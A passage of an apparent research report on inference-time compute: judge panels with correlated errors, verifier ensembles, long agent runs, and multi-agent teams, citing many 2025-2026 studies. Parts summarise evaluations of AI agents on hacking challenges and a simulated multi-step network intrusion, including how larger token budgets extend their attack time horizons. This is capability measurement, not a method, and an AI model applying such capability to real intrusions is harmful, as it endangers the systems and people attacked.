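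The difficulty lies in the word "independent". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, a panel of k models carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions. The best single model scored 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

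Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people disagree on many of the questions and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. But a different test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, also gave about two effective votes. The same pattern appears on questions with less ambiguous answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

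*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. If that continues, panels of models may become less useful as the models improve.

How much extra judging helps also varies by subject. Iyengar used eight language models to judge a Llama model's answers. On competition mathematics, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine judgments accepted slightly more correct answers and slightly more wrong ones than a single judgment did, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judgments raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

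### Combining verifiers

Giving more weight to reliable verifiers works better than counting them all equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many reward models and language-model judges. Weaver discards the worst verifiers and estimates how accurate the others are, mainly from how they agree with one another. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. With verifiers of up to about 70 billion parameters, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's average score on several reasoning and mathematics tests to 87.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7%, and GPT-4o scored 69.0%.

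This is one of the clearest cases of selection making up for a gap in training, but it does not hold in every subject. When Iyengar reused Weaver's published scores to choose among another Llama model's answers, accuracy was 86–93% on competition mathematics but only about 43% on GPQA, below the 46–49% from a single judgment by one of the eight judges. Weaver's method of estimating accuracy also commonly assumes that verifiers make independent errors, which Kohli's results make doubtful.

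Checking answers can take more computation than generating them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that earlier methods needed 10 to 128 times as much computation per question to beat a simple vote. They trained a small model, with 400 million weights, to imitate the group of verifiers. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%.

The evidence is more encouraging for software repair, because a judge can examine code in context. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, make eight attempts at each of 500 real software problems. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems, and at least one of the eight attempts solved 79.0%. Their system chose among the attempts by rejecting some and comparing the rest in pairs, without access to the benchmark's hidden tests, and solved 76.4%. This equals the published score of the much larger Claude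 Opus 4.5. Both cost roughly a dollar per problem, although the two sets of costs are not strictly comparable.

Further attempts would have added little, since going from eight to sixteen raised coverage only to 79.2%. In 89% of the system's remaining failures, none of the eight attempts was correct. Giving the judge better information was more useful where selection was weak. When the judge could see the surrounding code, the share of problems solved using a fixed set of another model's attempts rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also found that a badly matched judge sometimes gave worse results than picking no favourite at all.

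### Mixing models

A follower with several second-best models could split its attempts among them, hoping that one succeeds where another fails. If the models' errors were independent, the follower would do best to use the most accurate ones. But *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that when errors are correlated, a varied group with lower average accuracy can outperform a group of more accurate models that all fail on the same questions.

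Mixing different models has brought only modest gains so far. Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7B come from different developers but mostly struggled with the same mathematics problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing them would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. Even a very large mixture leaves some problems unsolved. Iyengar examined the results of 175 AI systems on 500 software problems and found 26 that no system solved.

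Mixing attempts from different models also makes selection harder, because it adds new kinds of wrong answers as well as right ones. In a small test on 81 geometry problems, Yue and Qu replaced 4 of a stronger model's 16 attempts with a weaker model's. Coverage rose by about a point and the accuracy of the selected answers fell by about a point, but differences this small may be due to chance. Bradley Brown had more success pooling attempts from his own software-repair system and four leading ones. At least one attempt was correct on 80.8% of problems, and the selected attempt was correct on 66.2%. The best combined entry then on the public leaderboard scored 62.8%.

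### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Every judgment uses compute that could have gone to another attempt, and no fixed split between the two works well on every task. In Iyengar's tests, where one judgment took as much compute as one attempt, using nine judgments per answer scored 1.7 percentage points below the best split in hindsight on competition mathematics and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Using one judgment per answer scored almost as well as the best split on mathematics but 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

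How strict a checker should be also depends on the number of attempts. When a software-repair agent had only one try, rejecting any attempt that a language-model checker rated below 50% lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. With four or more tries, a fairly strict threshold became worthwhile.

Iyengar proposes running a small trial on problems with known answers, measuring how often the models succeed and how often the checks fail, and using these rates to plan the full budget. On new problems, versions of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. A follower can do this only if it has problems with known answers that resemble the work it cares about.

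### Which work can be checked

The value of extra attempts varies greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | How to check a result | What limits repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs; faster versions of existing programs | An exact test by computer | Coverage |
| Software repairs and new programs | Tests of some cases | Mistakes that the tests miss |
| Calculations and multiple-choice questions with no answer key | Agreement among attempts, or a learned scorer | Common mistakes |
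| Legal or scientific analysis | Experts or AI judges | Experts' time, and errors that judges share |
| Strategy, long-range forecasts and research plans | Later events | The wait, and few chances to try again |

Tasks can move between these categories. Programmers can write more tests, and mathematicians can restate a problem in a formal language so that a computer can check the proof. This may take a lot of work, but one good check can sort any number of attempts, so it is especially useful to someone with compute to spare. It also has risks. For instance, a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant.

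For work near the bottom of the table, a hundred attempts may leave an expert with a hundred plausible documents to read. If each takes an hour, the follower needs two and a half weeks of the expert's working time to choose one, and the expert may still pick the wrong one.

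## Longer runs by one instance, and why newer models gain more from them

Repeated attempts help little when each one is too short to finish the job. For instance, a model breaking into a company network may have to steal one password before it can look for the next, so a thousand runs that each end after the first theft never reach the last machine. Extra inference compute has to go into a longer run here.

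### What an instance does with more tokens

A model without tools can spend extra tokens only on reasoning, but an agent can also use them to test its ideas. For example, it can write a program, run it and correct it using the error message, which provides information that reasoning alone could not have supplied.

A long run eventually fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Software around the model can get past this limit by compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had each model summarise its work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Runs could then continue for tens of millions of tokens, although a model may lose track of anything its summary leaves out.

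Longer reasoning can extend the range of problems that a model handles. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 logic problems of increasing length. With medium or high reasoning effort, the model was nearly perfect up to a length of 1,024, while with low effort it was less consistent at that length. At 2,048, accuracy fell even with high effort, to 94% on one wording of the problems and 65% on an equivalent wording, although the model had not run out of tokens.

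On some tasks, more reasoning helps very little. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 questions about images. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting made GPT-5.5 cost nearly 100 times as much per question but raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, far below human performance. The models failed to extract the right evidence from the picture, and writing more text about it did not help.

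A larger token limit also does not guarantee a longer run. In *ReasonLab* (2026), raising the limit on reasoning from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. The models used 7% to 20% of the higher limit.

### Running past the length seen in training

According to Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 seem to have gained from longer reasoning only up to about the lengths used in training. That is plausible, because if none of a model's training runs went beyond 100,000 tokens, reinforcement learning never rewarded it for keeping its work in order over a million.

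Some recent models keep improving far beyond their training lengths, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". To define it, Tillman takes a level N such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. This stops a single unusually long training task from changing the result. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N on a task, its ceiling is 20.
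- The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict. Let f be a curve fitted to performance below N. If performance at some larger amount x is f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)], the slope is p.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% at N and the earlier trend predicts 80% at 100 times N. If the model scores 70%, it has made half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. A model that cannot extrapolate at all has a slope of 0.

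Tillman believes that AI developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Ceilings are probably higher in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress, than in work where progress is hard to see. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because developers do not publish how much compute they used on each training task.

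Cybersecurity tests provide indirect evidence. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. In the past, extra budget had rarely changed results much because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Old and new models ran with the same type of supporting software, which suggests that much of the difference came from the models themselves.

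### When more thinking lowers accuracy

A model that has found the right answer may abandon it if it keeps reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counting problem that a model solved correctly within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had changed its answer from 220 to 198 to correct a supposed overcount.

Zhou and colleagues controlled how long two open models with 32 billion weights reasoned, by cutting them off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" when they were about to stop early. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. That decline is about half a problem, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning does harm. They also counted many more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right at these lengths, but those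 counts are hard to reconcile with such a small fall in accuracy. On 198 science questions, the decline was somewhat larger, from 55.6% with 10,000 tokens to 53.1% with 16,000.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models and found larger losses. On average across several benchmarks, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. After the peak came 41% to 74% of the reasoning. Most of the later steps changed nothing, and harmful changes were only somewhat more common than helpful ones.

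Longer reasoning can make models less accurate when a question contains irrelevant details. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added that there was a 61% probability that they were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when they reasoned for longer, because they kept trying to use the probability in the answer.

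These results mostly concern models that reason without outside feedback, and many of the models are small or old. They still matter to a compute-rich follower, because its simplest option is to make a weak model think for longer. The best length also depends on the problem's difficulty. For Zhou and colleagues' models, it was about 1,500 tokens on easy mathematics problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Beyond the best length, the follower would do better to use its remaining tokens for new attempts.

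### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the broadest tests of long runs. Their study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and seven benchmarks, though most models took only some of them. The main part compares three generations from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). For cybersecurity, the study reuses earlier results for ten models on 71 short hacking challenges and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

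In the main part, each model did ten runs of every task. In five, the software acknowledged each answer without revealing whether it was right. In the other five, it gave the model the result, and the run ended once an answer was fully correct. The model could revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. To avoid waste, the software ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

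The table compares the largest budget commonly used in published tests with the largest budget in this study. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
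| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. Increasing the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million.

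On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added almost nothing. The models had no tools for this benchmark and could not test their advice on a patient. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, but they also mention possible problems with the automatic grading and the supporting software.

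Telling the models whether their answers were right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting raised it by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, but on TerminalBench it let models make most of their gains within 5 submissions instead of 14.

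For all of these scores, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks that lacked feedback. HealthBench scores fell the most because models often improved an answer and then made it worse. A follower without a reliable way to check answers would therefore gain less from long runs than the table implies.

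### Longer tasks need more tokens

The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI looked at 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges and found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The results roughly follow a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about five times as many. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. (The institute's rule of thumb, given earlier, rises faster than this and is only a rough guide.)

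A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimated the length of hacking challenge that the best models complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

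If tokens had been the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least twentyfold, given the relation between task length and token use. It grew less, which suggests that the models failed many longer tasks for other reasons, such as lacking skills or not noticing their mistakes.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests that an AI system's cost at first rises in line with the length of the task, much as a human worker's does. Beyond some point, each further increase in length takes a disproportionate amount of extra compute. On easily checked work, for instance, doubling the length of task a model can handle might take eight times the compute. With a better model, the first phase extends to longer tasks. These estimates are informed guesses, not measurements, but they explain how a new model can use far more tokens than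 an old one because it is doing larger tasks, without being less efficient.

This matters for a follower because compute often doesn't limit the leader. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. The leader can also easily afford a long run on a single important task.

### Do larger budgets widen the gap between models?

Two scores at a single compute budget are not enough to answer this question. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He wants testers to publish curves of performance against compute, and developers to allow for people who spend heavily on inference when they plan for dangerous capabilities.

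METR has compared several ways of summarising such curves: the score at a fixed cost, the score at which a model levels off, the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the gain from each further increase in spending. Which is best depends on how new models differ from old ones. A follower can make up the difference by spending more if new models only lower the cost of a given score, but not if they reach scores that old models never attain. METR sees some evidence that new models do reach such scores, and that their advantage is largest at high spending.

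McFadyen and colleagues' results contain evidence of both patterns. In the table below, the second column gives the share of tasks that every model solved in at least two of its runs. The third column compares the oldest and newest models on those tasks, using only successful runs. Its ratios are calculated from the study's statistical estimates. The last two columns give rank correlations with release date, where 1 means newer models always did better and 0 means there was no pattern.

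| Benchmark | Tasks solved by every model | Tokens the oldest model needed, relative to the newest | Newer models score higher at the largest budget | Newer models gain faster from extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 38% | 2.5 times | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 58% | 1.6 times | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 33% | too few tasks to estimate | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | no clear difference | 0.73 | 0.07 |
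| SWE-Bench Pro | 71% | 1.3 times | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 22% | 1.6 times | 0.07 | −0.07 |

On tasks that every model could solve, the oldest model needed at most about two and a half times as many tokens as the newest. A follower with plenty of compute could easily supply the extra tokens, but it would also need compute for more failed runs, since newer models usually succeeded more consistently.

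More compute has difficulty making up for a weaker model on tasks that older models could not solve at all. Going from the oldest model to the newest raised the chance of solving a typical task repeatedly by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 points on the hacking challenges, but only 4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. On several benchmarks, these gains came mostly from the harder tasks. The two oldest models also levelled off sooner on FrontierMath, and in The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before the budget ran out.

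Newer models clearly gain more from each extra token on the hacking challenges, where the gains of ten models rise almost exactly in order from oldest to newest. The same is probably true on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, although six models are too few to be sure. There is little or no sign of it on the other three benchmarks.

Other studies are similarly mixed. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length and still scored poorly. But Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found no consistent change over time in how much models gained per token, although the number of tokens they could use before they stopped improving did grow on most of the benchmarks. Most of the paper's benchmarks consist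 of self-contained questions, so the result fits the weak pattern on Humanity's Last Exam.

Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It gained five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on some easier benchmarks, perhaps because the larger one already solved most of the problems. Extra inference may therefore widen the gap between the models on hard tasks and narrow it on easy ones.

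### When an older model catches up

A weaker model with a large budget can match a stronger one with a small budget. In AISI's hacking tests, one model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, compared with about 2 hours for the best models. With 50 million tokens, its horizon was about 4 hours. If its horizon grew steadily on a logarithmic scale between these two budgets, it needed about six times the tokens to match the best models' 2 hours. Ruiloba Portilla found a similar tradeoff on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute used 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that the more heavily trained models reached with 111,000.

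But when the best models also had 50 million tokens, their horizon was 14 hours. The difference between the two grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours.

This comparison looks less dramatic as a ratio. The best models' horizon was 3 times as long at the small budget and 3.5 times as long at the large one. But equal ratios of task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-analysed METR's software tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above about half an hour, though, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. If the same is true of hacking challenges, the extra budget widened this gap only slightly.

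The trend across models suggests a larger effect. For models released over the past year, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. On that trend, two models whose horizons differ threefold at the smaller budget would differ nearly sixfold at the larger one. A follower that measures its lag with short runs could therefore badly underestimate how far behind it is.

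AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since each model usually makes only a few runs per task. But if many are real, a follower might benefit from keeping several older models and trying each on important problems.

A weak model can also use many tokens with little benefit. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used about 2.7 times as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored less than half as high. A slightly cheaper OpenAI model came second using half as many tokens as Sol. High token use can therefore be a sign that a model is doing poorly, but the benchmark did not vary each model's budget, so these results don't show how DeepSeek's model would score with even more tokens.

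### One long run or several shorter ones

A follower with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with the whole budget to ten independent runs with a tenth of the budget each. They counted a task as solved by the ten runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead (tokens) |
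|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Shorter runs are much better on self-contained questions, where a model can reach an answer quickly and a fresh start may avoid an earlier mistake. When a task requires many steps with tools, splitting the token budget into shorter runs helps only if each run has enough tokens to finish, which takes at least 2 million per run on SWE-Bench Pro.

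The comparison probably makes the shorter runs look better than they are. Most of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a single long run often left much of its budget unused, while ten separate runs could use more of the budget. On HealthBench, noisy grading may have added to the gain, because a method that counts only the best of ten attempts benefits from scores that are too high and ignores those that are too low. McFadyen and colleagues found that the automatic grader's errors were as often too low as too high and argue that they cancel out, but that argument doesn't account for counting only the best attempt.

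Splitting the budget into several short runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Longer runs tend to widen an older model's disadvantage on hard tasks, but separate attempts tend to narrow it, provided that whoever runs the model can tell which attempt succeeded.

How long an agent keeps working also matters, because many agents stop early. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of agents working on research and software tasks with limits of 2 to 20 hours. On one benchmark, AutoLab, agents chose to end 66% of runs, typically after about a third of the time allowed. On the other, FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the deadline. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, even if it had not improved their score. Comparable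 runs that continued gained another 5 to 7 points out of 100 by the deadline.

Zheng and colleagues then used the records to work out how different rules for restarting agents would have performed. Starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limit. Replacing an agent that was still working with a fresh run after a tenth of the time limit lowered scores by more than 5 points on both benchmarks. On AutoLab, continuing was better even when the agent had made no progress for 30% of the time allowed. A new run has to repeat the useful work that a stalled run has already done.

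These rules require little beyond extra computing time, so a follower could adopt them, but so could the leader. On AutoLab, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 typically worked for nearly all of the time allowed, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used about a fifth of it. Restarting agents that quit helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most, by 13.4 and 7.3 points respectively.

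## Many instances working on one problem

A single agent does one thing at a time, no matter how many tokens it can use. Extra instances can work in parallel, but how much they help depends on how they divide the work.

When instances work on separate tasks, output grows in proportion to their number. A hundred agents working on unrelated bugs fix about a hundred times as many as one agent, as long as each can fix its own. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) links this to Gustafson's law, the principle that extra processors are useful for doing more work in the same time even when they can't finish a fixed job much sooner. Separate attempts at the same task raise coverage instead. Instances can also work on one task as a team. This matters most to a compute-rich follower with a hard problem, because the team might solve something that none of its members could solve alone.

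### How a team works

In one common design, an instance acts as the coordinator. It splits the task into pieces, starts other instances called sub-agents and gives each one instructions and tools. The sub-agents work in parallel and report back, and the coordinator merges their results or hands out more work. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for systems in which the coordinator decides during the job which sub-agents to create.

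Each sub-agent has its own context window, so a team can read far more text than one instance could hold at once. But the coordinator sees only what the sub-agents report, so it may miss details they leave out.

Flat teams have no coordinator. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which each agent claims a numbered slot, declares an approach that differs from those already claimed, and then posts its results to a shared log, with evidence. The instructions tell agents to adopt another member's approach only if it is clearly better, and even then to keep some variation of their own, so that the team doesn't settle on one idea too early.

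### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps can't start until others finish. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the resulting limit on speed. If a fraction s of the work is sequential and the rest divides perfectly among N instances, the team finishes faster than one instance by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a fraction s of a job must be done sequentially, the speedup from using N instances approaches 1/s as N grows. Suppose a job takes one instance ten hours, two of which are sequential. Eight instances can split the other eight hours of work and finish the job in three hours. Eighty instances need two hours and six minutes. No number of instances can finish in less than two hours, so the speedup can't exceed fivefold.

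| Instances | 5% sequential | 20% sequential | 50% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times faster | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the effort spent on coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of instances, N, by an efficiency factor, E. If coordination wastes half of everyone's effort, ten instances do the work of five, and the speedup on a task that is 20% sequential drops from 3.6 to 2.8. In practice, the waste may grow with the team, because if all members talk to one another, the number of pairs rises from 10 in a team of five to 4,950 in a team of a hundred.

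Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested the law on teams of up to five agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). Each team had twenty programming subtasks, and the share that depended on other subtasks varied. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, speedups followed the predicted order, with the largest on the most parallel work, and the median was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median was 0.88, meaning a typical team was slower than one agent.

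The self-organised teams lost time because members edited the same file at once, overwrote earlier work or started on a function before the code it relied on existed. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. But assigning work in advance didn't help much when most subtasks depended on one another. In those cases, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

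Larger commercial systems also fall well short of proportional speedups. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, claims in *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* that up to 100 sub-agents working together are 4.5 times as fast as sequential work. Moonshot's *Agent Swarm* gives the same figure for a later version with up to 300. If a typical job used 100 sub-agents, a speedup of 4.5 would imply that about 21% of the work was sequential under Amdahl's law. Many jobs probably use fewer, which would imply a smaller sequential share. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trains the coordinator with a measure called "critical steps", which penalises it for creating sub-agents without achieving real parallel progress.

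### When dividing a budget makes results worse

Amdahl's law concerns speed, but teams can also give better or worse answers than a single agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the members worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. The others had a coordinator, debate between members, or both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, and gave teams and single agents the same total computation.

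| Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes, measured relative to the single agent's rate, averaged −0.3% across all designs and benchmarks. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while others study regulation and operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were available instantly, and used up its budget on messages.

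Members that worked separately did worst overall, with a 37% success rate compared with 47% for a single agent. The study is often associated with the finding that such teams amplify errors 17-fold, but that figure is an estimate of extra work found in the agents' records. Their rate of failed tasks was only about 1.2 times the single agent's. Designs with a coordinator or debate had success rates between 45% and 48%, partly because members could catch one another's mistakes. (Instances of one model still share many of its errors, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many members add independent evidence.)

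Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That would favor the follower, whose weaker model has more room to improve. But the threshold is based on only six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues treat the statistical interaction behind it as suggestive after accounting for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

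The token budgets were also tiny. Each trial averaged about 4,800 tokens, or around 1,200 per member for a team of four, while the long runs described earlier used millions. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a team divides a small budget. A compute-rich follower would more likely give every member a full budget, which can produce very different results.

### When members build on one another's discoveries

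Park and colleagues tested teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. Each team member got the same budget as an agent working alone. Teams of five finished 8.0% of games, while the best of five separate agents finished 2.2%. It took 33 separate agents to match the teams, and they used nearly five times as many tokens.

Nearly all of the gain in finished games came from a few of the 25 games. In one, all 64 single agents failed, but 65% of the teams succeeded. Giving one agent five times the usual number of moves did not produce the same result, so the larger total budget alone does not explain the teams' advantage. But five agents sharing one agent's allowance did worse than a single agent.

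A three-hour packing problem shows how sharing ideas can help. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One member of a three-agent team suggested placing pieces where they touch the most filled squares, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. Another member read the suggestion and wrote a version fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. The third extended it to count contact with the walls. Their program scored 0.945, the best result from 20 such teams. The best result from the same number of agents working alone, 60, was 0.883.

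This kind of progress depends on a reliable score that members can use to decide whose work to build on. On command-line tasks that often lacked such feedback, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

### Many small teams or one large one

Wang and colleagues compared ways to organise 100 agents on twelve open-ended tasks with automatic scoring, such as speeding up programs for AI chips and completing formal proofs. Most runs lasted 12 hours and used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. One team of 100 did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

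A simple model explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n independent samples is expected to score

μ + σ × a(n)

where a(n) is 0 for one sample, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The measured results were 81.5 and 95.1. One team of 100 is a single sample and gains nothing from selection, so it has to rely on a higher mean. But the mean fell on all four tasks as teams grew from 64 to 100 members.

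The prediction is less accurate when scores don't follow a bell curve, and it got the direction wrong on three of the twelve tasks. Each task also had only about ten teams, and even fewer of the largest ones. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of ten were ahead at every budget on only three of eight tasks, partly because single agents already did well on several of the others.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, teams did worse with a manager. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the 76.5 average for teams without one. Workers in the managed teams had to wait for the manager's instructions and could not see one another's findings.

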